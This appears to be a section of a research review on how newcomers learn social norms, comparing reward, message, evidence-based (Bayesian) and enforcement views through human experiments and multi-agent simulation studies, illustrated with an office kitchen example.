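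Many animal species learn well from reward. If that ability were enough to learn from evaluative feedback, we would expect animals to use such feedback regularly to train their young and their partners, but Ho and colleagues found little sign of this. In one study, macaque mothers used a puckered face to encourage their infants to walk to them, but the infants who got this encouragement walked significantly more than the others in only one of twelve weeks. Ho and colleagues suggest that feedback is less useful to animals that are worse at working out what others intend, though they accept that it may also be hard to spot in the wild.

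The best evidence comes from people who received the feedback themselves. Ho and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Meyer and others in which people reacted well to praise and badly to criticism from a teacher who didn't know their ability. The pattern reversed when people thought the teacher did know it, presumably because a teacher who praises you for something easy can't think much of you. The same words had opposite effects depending on what the listener thought the teacher believed, which is hard to explain if praise is simply pleasant. However, these experiments measured how people felt and how able they thought they were, and didn't test whether they learned a rule.

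Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) tested compliance directly with two versions of an experiment. In one, the punisher could benefit from punishing, and in the other a third party could, but people's outcomes were the same in both. People complied less when the punisher could benefit. Self-serving punishment also reduced the stigma of selfish behaviour, which suggests that people had drawn a conclusion about the norm and weren't just annoyed with the punisher. A learner who responded only to the size of the penalty would have behaved the same in both versions.

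The reward view can still explain some of the other evidence well. Harmless punishments may work because disapproval is unpleasant or because it often comes before something worse, and a reward learner can respond to both. Masclet and colleagues (2003), for example, let players send each other disapproval points that had no effect on earnings. If such points change what players do, the cause might be the message or the unpleasantness, so even games like this can't fully separate the two views. The message view also depends on rewards being pleasant in the first place. As Ho and colleagues point out, if treats and shocks were arbitrary signals, trainers could just as easily use treats to mean "wrong", and it's hard to imagine anyone doing that.

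People do not always punish in order to communicate, so someone who looks for a lesson in every punishment will sometimes find one that nobody intended. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports experiments in which people paid to punish unfair players even when the target would never find out, though they punished more when the target would. In *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, players punished partners who had cheated them in a game. They punished less if they could tell the partner how they felt, but they still punished a good deal.

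The problem is larger still with everyday sanctions. Ho and colleagues give the example of a man whose friends can't help laughing when he passes gas. He would be wrong to conclude that they want him to do it more often. The colleague in the kitchen may have frowned without meaning to, and people who avoid the newcomer or gossip about her are usually not trying to teach her anything. She can still learn from an involuntary frown, or from a conversation that stops when she walks in, but she has to ask what caused the reaction, since there is no message to interpret.

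## The view that sanctions are evidence about a shared rule

On the evidence view, the newcomer can learn from the frown even if her colleague meant nothing by it. She considers which rules would make a frown likely at that moment, and does the same for everything else people do in the kitchen, such as who washes up and what they leave in the sink. She can learn as much from a frown at someone else's pan as from a frown at her own.

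She starts by assuming that people in the office share some rules, though she doesn't know which. She lists candidates, such as "no pans in the sink", "nothing in the sink" and "no rule at all", and gives each some initial belief. After each observation, she uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards the candidates that made it more likely. Because she assumes the rule is shared, she can combine evidence from different people, such as one person's frown and another's clean pan. To learn each colleague's own tastes, she would have to watch them one by one.

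### Three frowns at pans

Suppose people can leave ten kinds of thing in the sink, and three of them are pans: a frying pan, a saucepan and a wok. In her first week the newcomer sees three frowns, all at pans. Both "no pans" and "nothing in the sink" forbid what she saw. But if sanctioned cases are a random draw from what the rule forbids, "no pans" guarantees that each frown will be at a pan, while "nothing in the sink" gives each frown only a 3 in 10 chance of being at one. The likelihood ratio is

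(10/3)³ ≈ 37

so the three frowns favour "no pans" by about 37 to 1. Even if she had at first thought "nothing in the sink" ten times as likely, she should now favour "no pans" by almost 4 to 1. If people minded mugs and plates too, it would be quite a coincidence for all three frowns to land on pans.

Psychologists call this the size principle. If a rule forbids *k* equally likely kinds of thing, it gives any particular series of *n* examples a probability of (1/*k*)ⁿ, so each new example favors the smallest rule that fits. May (2023) explains this with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides, rolls it twelve times and never gets more than a five. A six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as a ten-sided one to produce that result.

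Frowns may not occur at random as dice rolls do. If the newcomer cooks only eggs and notices only reactions to her own washing-up, both rules predict that every frown she sees will be at a pan, so the ratio is 1. The size principle helps only if other things could also have drawn a frown. If people leave all sorts of things in the sink but nine in ten of them are pans, three frowns at pans favour "no pans" by only about 1.4 to 1.

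### How people learn rules from examples

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used the size principle to explain why many moral rules forbid doing something but not allowing it to happen. A rule about pans might require only that the newcomer not leave her own in the sink, or it might also require her to wash the ones other people leave there. Her own pans are a subset of all the pans, so if colleagues frown only at whoever left the pan, the size principle favours the narrower rule.

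In experiments described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged new cases. When the examples showed someone causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to other acts that caused similar outcomes, but not to people who had merely failed to prevent one. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough. The size principle has most of its effect when examples are repeated, so something else probably contributed. Ayars and Nichols suggest that, rather than having an innate bias, people expect a new rule to be about acts because most of the rules they have already learned are.

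However, many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as May's example of unwashed dishes. The newcomer could learn a rule against an omission from examples the narrower rule can't explain, such as a frown at someone who walked past a dirty pan. But she would learn much less from a frown than from the evidence in Nichols's account, which, as May points out, is mostly testimony from parents or other people about what counts as a violation.

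Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (*Rational learners and parochial norms*, 2023) tested the size principle by asking whom a rule covers. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, in most versions from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore an item such as a ribbon. A video labelled four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

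| Share of islanders in the group with the four violators | Judgements that the rule also covered the other group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 80% | 48% |

The size principle predicts this trend. If a rule covered everyone, four violators would be much less likely to all come from a small minority than from a large majority. But people drew much weaker conclusions than the arithmetic supports. If the two rules start out equally likely, four violators from a 20% minority make the narrower rule (1/0.2)⁴, or 625, times as likely as the broader one, yet more than a quarter of judgements still extended the rule to the other group. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may lean towards rules that include everyone. Participants may also have doubted that the examples in the video were picked at random.

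Partington and colleagues also ran a version with 120 children. Those aged seven and eight took the size of the groups into account, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone. It helps a newcomer to notice who gets frowned at. If it is always people from sales, and sales is a fifth of the office, the rule may apply only to them.

People also make assumptions about cases the examples leave out. In the experiments reported in *Unspoken Rules*, participants who had learned prohibitions assumed that everything else was allowed, and those who had learned permissions assumed that everything else was forbidden. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* proposes that learners also tend to take an unfamiliar "Don't!" as a rule, even when the speaker may only be giving advice.

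### Inferring a norm from behaviour

Newcomers seldom get labelled examples. They mostly see how people behave, and occasionally see someone react. Tan and Ong studied this situation using stories about an abandoned tray and dropped litter, and tested how closely people's judgements matched a Bayesian model.

Some participants estimated the model's inputs, such as how likely it was that the norm existed, that the diner wanted to return the tray, and that a diner who wanted to return it would do so with or without a norm. From these estimates, the model calculated what people should believe after seeing each action. Tan and Ong then compared its results with what participants said they believed when asked directly. They tried several versions of the model, which differed in how norms and desires affect behaviour.

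| Version of the model | Correlation with judgements, tray | Correlation with judgements, litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms influence both desires and actions | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Norms and independent desires both influence actions | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Norms influence actions only through desires | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Desires only | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Norms only | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The correlations are high, but they are weak evidence that people reason about norms. In the tray story, a model without norms did as well as the version in the top row, which Tan and Ong favour overall. The participants' estimates are better evidence that people treat norms as a separate influence, because participants thought a norm would make someone more likely to return the tray whether or not that person wanted to. Many participants were certain from the start that the norms existed, so they had little to learn.

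In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using cartoon characters whose customs nobody could know in advance. Participants began about 50% sure that a group had a particular norm about how to move. In the third experiment, their belief rose to 85% if every character moved as the norm required, rose to 75% if three quarters did, and fell to 32% if only a quarter did. Participants saw no sanctions. In the first two experiments, a Bayesian model predicted the judgements better than a model that only counted conforming characters, though the evidence for the Bayesian model was borderline on the strictest test. Duan and colleagues also disagree with Tan and Ong about desires, because their best model treated norms and desires as independent.

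### A program that watches for sanctions

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that learns norms from both behaviour and sanctions. The program observes agents travelling through a network of 35 points. A norm might forbid agents to visit some point, or require them to go straight from one point to another. The program tracks the odds that each of 1,932 possible norms exists, compared with there being no norms at all.

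The program can recognise a sanction but can't tell what it is for. In the experiments, it assumed that others notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those, and that at each step there is a 1% chance of someone punishing the traveller for reasons of their own. If a norm exists and the traveller has just broken it, the probability of a sanction is therefore

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

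If there are no norms, the probability of a sanction is 0.01. A sanction multiplies the odds of each norm the traveller has just broken by about 98, and an unsanctioned violation divides those odds by about 50.

Colleagues never sanction violations so reliably, but the formula also works for sparse sanctions. If people sanctioned only 15% of violations, roughly the rate at which bystanders reprimanded strangers in the street experiments, one sanction would still multiply the odds by about 16. If colleagues also frowned at 5% of innocent acts, the figure would drop to about 4. A newcomer can therefore learn a lot from a few frowns when unfounded ones are rare, but much less when colleagues are irritable.

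The program also learns from the agents' routes. If four routes lead to a destination and a norm rules out two, an agent that obeys the norm will take each of the other two half the time instead of a quarter. Each journey along a permitted route therefore almost doubles the odds that the norm holds. The size principle applies here to what people do, as it did earlier to what they punish.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the program in a network with seven real norms. After 20 journeys by agents that almost always tried to comply, it treated 96% of the permitted routes as allowed, but only 65% of the routes it would have taken complied with the norms. When agents ignored the norms 30% of the time, the figures were 85% and 67%. Two earlier methods did far worse. One depended on seeing violations and the other on seeing compliance, and both inferred so many norms that they ruled out nearly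 every permitted route.

### A newcomer in the orchard

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) left sanctions out and asked how much an artificial newcomer could learn just by watching. Their simulated agents pick and eat apples, which grow back more slowly if the agents strip the orchards or let the river get dirty.

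Norms in this world are explicit rules. A prohibition specifies an action and a result it must not have, such as stepping onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline: a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within 20 steps. Three experienced agents follow two prohibitions and three obligations. The newcomer considers 68 candidates, starts with a 5% belief in each, and updates after every step:

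P(norms | actions) ∝ P(actions | norms) × P(norms)

To calculate P(actions | norms), the newcomer works out what the others would do if they wanted apples and knew the norms. An agent passing up easy apples is therefore evidence of a norm against taking them. The newcomer assumes that everyone else already knows the norms, so it doesn't have to work out what each agent believes about them. It also simplifies the calculation by updating its belief in each candidate norm as if no other norm existed. Once its belief in a norm reaches 95%, it starts to obey that norm. Getting there from 5% requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 361.

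After 300 steps, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. Some of the others overlapped with real ones, such as a duty to clean the river at 40% dirt as well as at 30%. Others arose by accident. Cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty and concluded that moving was then forbidden. An office worker would make the same mistake if she never saw anyone microwave fish and decided it was banned, when nobody there likes fish.

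The newcomer made the opposite mistake about a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay, which was hard, and the newcomer often concluded that they had no such duty. Sanctions would probably have helped, because agents could have objected to a missed payment. Oldenburg and Tan point out that sanctions would give their agents both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply.

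They also tested whether norms survive when the population changes. Six agents died at a fixed age, and novices replaced them. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each role had only two agents, so a new cleaner had one other cleaner to learn from. Agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps and often abandoned long tasks halfway, which made the obligations even harder to spot.

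In a final experiment, three novices started with no norms to learn. Each assumed that the others knew the rules and mistook some of their habits for norms. When a novice began to follow these supposed norms, the others took this as more evidence that the norms were real. The group often converged on silly rules, such as not moving while facing east.

Oldenburg and Tan report that their method needs orders of magnitude less experience than model-free learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties without a model of its world. Their newcomer took 300 steps, and they cite model-free agents that took millions. The step counts are correct, but the comparison isn't a fair test of the evidence view against the reward view. The newcomer started with a reasonably accurate model of its world and of the other agents, had a list that included all the right answers, and was designed to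 obey whatever norms it found. A model-free agent starts with none of this. The newcomer also learned from behaviour, while some of the agents in the comparison learned from sanctions. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that their method needed more computation too. A fairer experiment would give both kinds of learner the same initial knowledge and let them see the same sanctions.

The head start is quite realistic, though, for a comparison with people. The newcomer in the office already knows what pans are for and what her colleagues probably want from a kitchen. If model-free agents spend most of their millions of steps learning that sort of thing, the speed at which people pick up norms is not strong evidence against the reward view. General knowledge isn't always enough, however. Language models have plenty of it, but in *NormGym* their beliefs hardly improved when they saw others comply.

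### Where the candidate rules come from

Both programs can select only norms that their designers allowed for. If the true norm isn't among them, the program can't learn it, however much evidence it gets. Suppose the office rule is that the newest arrival does everyone's dishes, but the newcomer never thinks of this. She will take the first frown as support for "no pans", wash her own pan, and be puzzled when the frowns continue. A critic can fairly say that the designers did the hardest part of the learning when they decided which norms to consider.

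One reply is that a designer can supply a grammar instead of a list. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) uses a grammar that can generate infinitely many norms. Its program starts with a random norm and repeatedly replaces a random part of it. Whether the program keeps a change depends on how well the new norm explains the observations and how probable it is under the grammar, which generally gives shorter norms a higher probability.

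They tested the program on a simulated robot that sorted coloured blocks into three zones. After placing a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could go in zone 3. The program ranked this norm, or an equivalent one, as the most probable when the robot ignored the norm in at most a quarter of its runs. When the robot ignored it more often, the program sometimes concluded that there was no norm. Separate searches failed to converge, so the program's probabilities for other candidate norms are less reliable.

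A grammar weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the designers still chose the vocabulary. This grammar has words only for colours, shapes and zones, so the program could never discover a norm about who owns a block. People have a much larger vocabulary, and they bring rules from every kitchen they have used. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could supply artificial learners with candidate rules in a similar way.

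The experiments with people don't show how well this works when a norm is truly unfamiliar. Tan and Ong stated the norm in their questions, so participants never had to think of it themselves. Partington and colleagues asked participants to state the rule in their own words, but the island in their experiment had two groups and one item of clothing, so there were few rules to think of.

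## The view that norms are patterns of group enforcement

On the enforcement view, the office has a rule about pans only if people there would reliably disapprove of anyone who abandoned one. There is no further rule behind the frowns for the newcomer to discover, and she helps maintain the norm once she starts to frown at abandoned pans too.

This view is based on *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* by Hadfield and Weingast (2014), a legal scholar and a political scientist. They wanted to explain how people come to follow rules that no state enforces. They found that most earlier writers had assumed either that a government was strong enough to punish offenders or that people like fairness or want to obey the law. Their own account relies on neither assumption. In it, ordinary people punish an offender by no longer cooperating with him or by damaging his reputation.

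In this account, members of a group share a classification of acts as punishable or not, and each decides individually whether to punish. If enough of them do, people comply, because even selfish people avoid doing what others punish. The classification may come from a court or a council of elders. It may also exist only in people's behaviour, in which case a newcomer has to infer it from which tempting acts people avoid and which they punish.

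### Why people have to punish the same things

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five colleagues each frown at 10% of the acts that annoy them. As before, the newcomer gains 1 by leaving a pan unwashed and loses 5 for each frown. If only one colleague minds pans, leaving one draws 0.1 frowns on average and is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so she keeps doing it. The other four each mind something different (frying smells, borrowed mugs, loud calls or open windows), and if those acts also gain her 1 each, she keeps doing them too. If all five minded pans instead, leaving one would draw 0.5 frowns on average and be worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so she would wash up. A newcomer who did all five things would draw the same number of frowns on average in both cases, but the frowns deter her only when they fall on the same act.

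The formal model behind the account has a seller and two buyers. The seller can cut costs at either buyer's expense, and only a boycott by both would stop him. Each buyer has their own idea of what counts as cheating, which the other can't see. If one complains, the other doesn't know whether it's about real cheating or a personal quirk. They can act together only if they have a public way of classifying what the seller did.

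Buyers also need a reason to join a boycott. A buyer whom the seller treated well loses out by boycotting, and he doesn't care about the buyer who was cheated. But if he doesn't join, everyone will conclude that joint punishment has broken down, and the seller can then cheat him too. He has this motive only if he expects the same classification to protect him later. Hadfield and Weingast therefore predict that such an arrangement will last only if the institution behind the classification is stable, open, clear and universal.

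The motive is much weaker in a larger group. With two buyers, one person's failure to punish is decisive and easy to see. In an office of forty, one colleague's silence wouldn't convince anyone that the washing-up rule had lapsed, and most witnesses to everyday violations do stay silent. People may punish for other reasons, such as an inborn taste for it or fear of criticism if they let an offence pass. Why people punish when it has a downside for them remains an open question.

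### Normative competence

If norms are patterns of enforcement, a newcomer needs a general skill, normative competence, more than a list of rules. She has to notice sanctions, even quiet ones such as fewer invitations to lunch, work out what she did to prompt them, and adjust well. She also has to predict how people would react to something she hasn't tried yet, and know whom to ask when she can't tell.

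One can measure this skill by comparing the newcomer's performance with that of someone who knew from the start what the group punishes and how. The smaller the gap, the more competent she is. The comparison has to cover many groups, because someone who had only memorised one office's rules would do well there and badly elsewhere. Even an excellent learner may not close the gap completely, because the only way to discover some rules may be to break them and be punished.

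Competence in this sense doesn't guarantee compliance, because a newcomer who is very good at predicting disapproval also knows when a violation would probably go unpunished. Complying means keeping to the group's classification even in those cases.

### Silly rules as a test of enforcement

People also need to know whether their group still enforces its rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that silly rules, such as dress codes, help them find out. Unlike important rules, such as speed limits, silly rules don't directly benefit other people when someone follows them.

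Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part, including the feathers, keep the finished arrows warm, and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. He is also the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. The researchers take the others' reaction as the best evidence that the practices are norms, though an outsider might see them as inefficient habits. The Awá don't find the practices silly, because they associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors.

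In the model, members of a group meet in random pairs. At each meeting an outsider has a chance to break a rule, with one member as the potential victim and the other as a bystander. Some members are punishers, who punish every violation and signal this at a small loss to their own payoff. The outsider obeys if the bystander is a punisher and otherwise breaks the rule. When the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if he doesn't. When the rule is silly, the victim's payoff is zero either way. Ignoring the loss from signalling, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members know all the rules but not how many punishers there are. They estimate the share of punishers from the bystanders they meet, and they can leave permanently at any time.

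Members learn as much about a bystander from a meeting about a silly rule as from one about an important rule, and the victim risks nothing. In the model, meetings about silly rules are added to those about important ones, so if 90% of meetings concern silly rules, members make ten observations in the time that members of a group without silly rules make one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, the loss from not knowing how many punishers there are shrinks to zero as the share of silly meetings, *d*, approaches 1. In the proof, a member stays for 1/√(1 − *d*) meetings and then decides whether to leave. The expected number of those meetings that concern important rules is √(1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.9999, she attends 100 meetings, with an expected 0.01 important ones, so she learns a great deal at almost no risk.

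They also simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members under a range of conditions. Confident members began as if they had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, and unsure members as if they had met 1.2 and 0.8. Both kinds of member started with an estimate that 60% of the group were punishers, but one meeting with a non-punisher lowered the confident estimate to 59% and the unsure one to 40%. An unsure member could easily leave a good group after happening to meet non-punishers early on.

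| True share of punishers | Members' beliefs | Effect of many silly rules, in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Confident | Groups shrank and collapsed more often as signalling became more expensive |
| 60% | Unsure | With cheap signalling, more groups survived; at 90% silly meetings, about three quarters lasted 250 time steps |
| 40% | Unsure | With cheap signalling, groups collapsed sooner |

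The faster collapse in the last row is good for the members, because they lose by staying in a group that no longer protects them. Silly rules are useful when people have become unsure how reliable their group is, and otherwise wasteful.

The result assumes that anyone who punishes one kind of violation punishes every kind, which wouldn't be true in many offices. If colleagues complain about mugs on the wrong shelf but ignore theft from the fridge, a newcomer can't learn from the complaints about mugs whether her lunch is safe. The members of these groups also knew the rules from the start. A real newcomer has to learn the silly rules too, and good sense won't help her much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that silly rules can differ between places for no reason, whereas important ones probably differ only for a reason.

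The model does help with an objection from earlier in the report, that a community could have a norm without ever sanctioning anyone. Outsiders in the model obey whenever the bystander is a punisher, so effective punishment never has to take place. A detectable readiness to punish sustains the rules. A defender of the enforcement view can say the same of a real norm that nobody breaks, though a newcomer then has to detect that readiness without seeing anyone punished.

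### An agent that punishes with its group

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built an early artificial agent that learns what its group punishes and joins in the punishment. No act in their games is a violation until the agents start to punish it, whereas in the game with the poisonous berry, the program defined violations and marked the offenders.

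Agents punish each other with a zap. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes the target from the game for a while. An agent has a sanctioning opportunity whenever it could zap another agent within range. Zapping counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval. A public record stores what the agent saw just before each opportunity and whether it zapped. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to gossip, or to a database of every time one driver honked at another.

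Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a small neural network that looks at a scene *c* and outputs a probability Ψ(*c*) that an agent would zap. The training measures its errors by cross-entropy:

loss = −*z* log Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))

Here *z* is 1 if a zap followed and 0 if it didn't. If the classifier gives a zap a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 when a zap follows and about 2.3 when it doesn't. Training lowers the average loss, so confident mistakes count heavily.

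If zaps are rare, a classifier could do well by always predicting that nothing will happen. To prevent this, training gives zaps and non-zaps equal total weight. Ψ(*c*) then exceeds one half whenever a scene is more common before zaps than before non-zaps. Suppose agents meet freeloaders and workers equally often, and zap freeloaders at 10% of opportunities and workers at 2%. The classifier would settle at about 0.64 for a freeloader and 0.24 for a worker. It would class freeloading as disapproved even though 90% of it goes unpunished.

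The agent then receives a bonus or a penalty according to whether it punishes with the group:

- +α if it zaps where Ψ(*c*) is at least one half
- −β if it zaps where Ψ(*c*) is below one half
- 0 if it doesn't zap

In the main experiments, β was twice α (0.4 and 0.2 in one game, 2 and 1 in the other). The agent is not penalised for letting an offence pass. It learns to comply through ordinary reward learning, because being zapped reduces its reward, and the design adds a separate motive to enforce.

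In one game, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. But half the agents get twice as much from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and none prefer blue. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the other game, agents eat apples that grow well only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and each agent would rather leave the cleaning to others. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it last did, and it tends to turn grey if the agent only eats.

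Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the clean-up game 10 times. In both, agents with the classifier and the bonus earned more as a group than agents without them, even after subtracting the reward they lost when zapped and leaving out the bonus itself. They zapped about as often as the other agents in the berry game and more often in the clean-up game, so the gain must have come from a change in how they used their zaps rather than from punishing less.

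Some groups settled on blue berries. If agents happen to plant blue early and zap whoever isn't planting, the classifiers learn the pattern and the bonus strengthens it. An agent that switches to red alone risks more zaps, even though every agent would be at least as well off if they all switched together. Similarly, the newcomer could easily join an office where everyone would like to drop a custom but still frowns at anyone who does.

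Vinitsky and colleagues also changed parts of the design, using only the clean-up game, with ten runs for each change.

| Change to the agent | Collective return, in Vinitsky and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Classifier goes on learning, instead of stopping after 50 million steps | Rose sharply, then soon fell |
| Agents learn only from the sanctions they observe themselves | Higher than without the classifier, lower than with the public record |
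| Bonus and penalty both set to 0.9 | Slightly lower than in the main design, still higher than without the classifier |

The second change brings the agents closest to the newcomer's position, since nobody in an office sees every frown. The agents still benefited, but what they learned was probably noisier because they had fewer examples.

The first change points to a more serious weakness. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why the gains disappeared. Agents may have stopped doing what the group punished, so the record ran out of examples and the classifiers stopped labeling the act as wrong. Or agents may have kept zapping cooperative agents by accident, and the classifiers learned to recommend zapping them. Either way, these groups kept their gains only if the agents stopped updating their idea of what the group punished, whereas people have to maintain old norms while they learn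 new ones.

The experiment also leaves out the difficulty that Hadfield and Weingast consider central, which is giving punishers a reason to join in. Vinitsky and colleagues supplied that reason by rewarding each agent for punishing with the others, so the games show how a shared classification can form once the motive exists. Visible colours also made past conduct easy to judge, and the agents did not have to learn that a zap was a sanction.

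### The theory of appropriateness

People don't always know what counts as a sanction. In the 1970s the anthropologist Jean Briggs described living with Inuit people in northern Canada, who kept warning her against public displays of emotion. She misunderstood the warnings, and her hosts had to use increasingly strong sanctions before she understood. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) retells the story to show that what counts as a sanction is itself a convention.

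On this view, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, shared across a large group of strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. A family's habit of washing hands on coming home is too local to count. The conventions about how to show disapproval usually cover more people than the conventions about what to disapprove of. Someone who changes jobs within a city will have to learn new rules about pans, but she can probably interpret frowns the same way as before.

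Leibo and colleagues also stress that sanctions inform people other than the offender. If someone tells a friend that the president behaved appallingly, the president will probably never hear of it, but the friend learns something about how people expect a president to behave. Simple reward learning can't explain this, because nobody in the conversation did anything wrong or suffered for it. Similarly, a newcomer who hears colleagues complain about the pans her predecessor left can learn the rule without breaking it.

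Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model a person as something like a language model that continues patterns. In effect, she asks herself what someone like her does in a situation like this one, and acts on the answer. A sanction she has seen or heard about becomes part of the context and makes the disapproved act a less likely continuation. She doesn't need to assign a numerical value to the sanction or the act.

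Leibo and colleagues' account avoids a weakness of theories based on payoffs, which they say include those of Hadfield and Weingast and of Vinitsky and colleagues. Anyone who builds a payoff model has to choose the payoffs, usually with little evidence, and small changes to them can alter the result. This criticism applies to some extent to the zapping agents, whose designers tried several bonus sizes before choosing one. Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives affect people, but they think pattern completion can explain the same effects more simply.

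Their theory is this simple partly because it starts with a person who has already absorbed a culture, as a language model has from its training text. They acknowledge that it explains less about how children get that far, so it suits an adult new to an office better than a toddler. The claims that matter most here, that newcomers will adopt a group's norms and that groups will tend to keep the norms they have, are conjectures rather than results.

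### Norms and mere power

Reliable punishment does not seem to be enough to make something a norm. Suppose an office manager likes the seat by the window and is short with anyone else who takes it. Everyone can predict his reaction, so they sit somewhere else. If a norm is just whatever brings reliable punishment, the office has a norm about the window seat, but most people would say that the manager just has a bad temper. Similarly, a mugger reliably punishes refusal, but nobody thinks that his victims have learned a norm.

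The zapping agents can't make this distinction. They zap each other partly to keep rivals away from food, and the public record counts every zap as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may at first have learned a rule as simple as zapping an agent that might compete for a nearby berry. If so, they were labelling competition for food as wrongdoing.

Hadfield and Weingast can answer the case of the manager because their account requires many people to punish, guided by a shared classification, and only the manager enforces his claim to the seat. Hadfield and Weingast apply similar reasoning to governments. Econlib, an economics website, summarises them as arguing that a government cannot sustain law without mutual expectations and private enforcement, so even a ruler with an army depends on other people's cooperation.

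Leibo and colleagues can give a similar answer, since they require many people to reproduce the pattern because of precedent. If people start using the seat once the manager leaves, they were avoiding his temper rather than following a norm. Disapproval under a norm should also depend on the kind of act, not just on how inconvenient it was. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of the Turkana, herders in Kenya who sometimes raid other groups for cattle. A warrior who flees and one who is merely unskilled are both of little help in a raid, but the Turkana were more willing to endorse sanctions, such as criticism or a refusal to lend an animal, against the one who fled, who had broken a rule.

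A whole office is a harder case than a lone bully. Suppose colleagues start warning each other off the window seat to avoid the manager's moods, which spoil everyone's day. After a year they tut at visitors who sit there, and new arrivals tut because everyone else does. This looks like a norm on either account because the enforcement is widespread and follows precedent, even though it began as one man's power. Leibo and colleagues accept that some norms persist because of entrenched power. On their view, calling something a norm does not imply approval, and many norms do harm.

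On Bicchieri's account of normative expectations, colleagues who think one should leave the seat free still differ from colleagues who merely think it wise. Both groups might tut equally often, so the newcomer couldn't distinguish them by the tutting alone. She might learn more from how people treat the punisher. If colleagues back up a frown about a pan but roll their eyes when the manager snaps about his seat, they evidently regard the two differently. An eye-roll is also a sanction, aimed at the person who punished, so a proponent of the enforcement view can count it as evidence without asking what anyone privately believes. But the newcomer will see one only if she is there when someone punishes and someone else objects, which happens even less often than a frown.

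## What a learner can conclude when nobody objects

Most of the time, the newcomer's colleagues don't react. She leaves a pan in the sink, and a colleague walks past without saying anything. He may think leaving pans there is fine, he may mind but want to avoid an awkward moment, or he may not have looked.

On the reward view, she learns nothing from his silence. The value she assigns to leaving pans rises because she saved two minutes, and it would rise just as much if the kitchen were empty. On the message view, the meaning of his silence depends on how he usually responds. If he thanks everyone who washes up, it may be a rebuke. On the evidence view, his silence counts slightly against a rule, because he would have been more likely to frown if there were one. On the enforcement view, he could have objected but didn't, which amounts to a small act of approval.

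### How many silences cancel a frown

Suppose colleagues frown at 10% of the acts that break a rule and, out of bad temper, at 1% of the acts that don't. One frown multiplies the newcomer's odds that a rule exists by 0.10/0.01 = 10. One silence multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The number of silences that cancel one frown is therefore

ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 24

If she starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the rule exists, a frown raises them to 10 to 3, or a 77% probability. She would then have to leave about 24 more pans without a reaction to bring the odds back to 1 to 3. Even if the rule exists, there is an 8% chance that nobody would react to 24 pans in a row.

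The simple reward learner forgets much faster. In the earlier example, four unpunished pans were enough to undo the effect of three frowns, whereas a learner who reasons this way would need about 72. But the reward learner estimates the payoff of leaving a pan, not whether there is a rule against it. Even a newcomer who is certain of the rule may decide that saving two minutes is worth a 10% chance of a frown.

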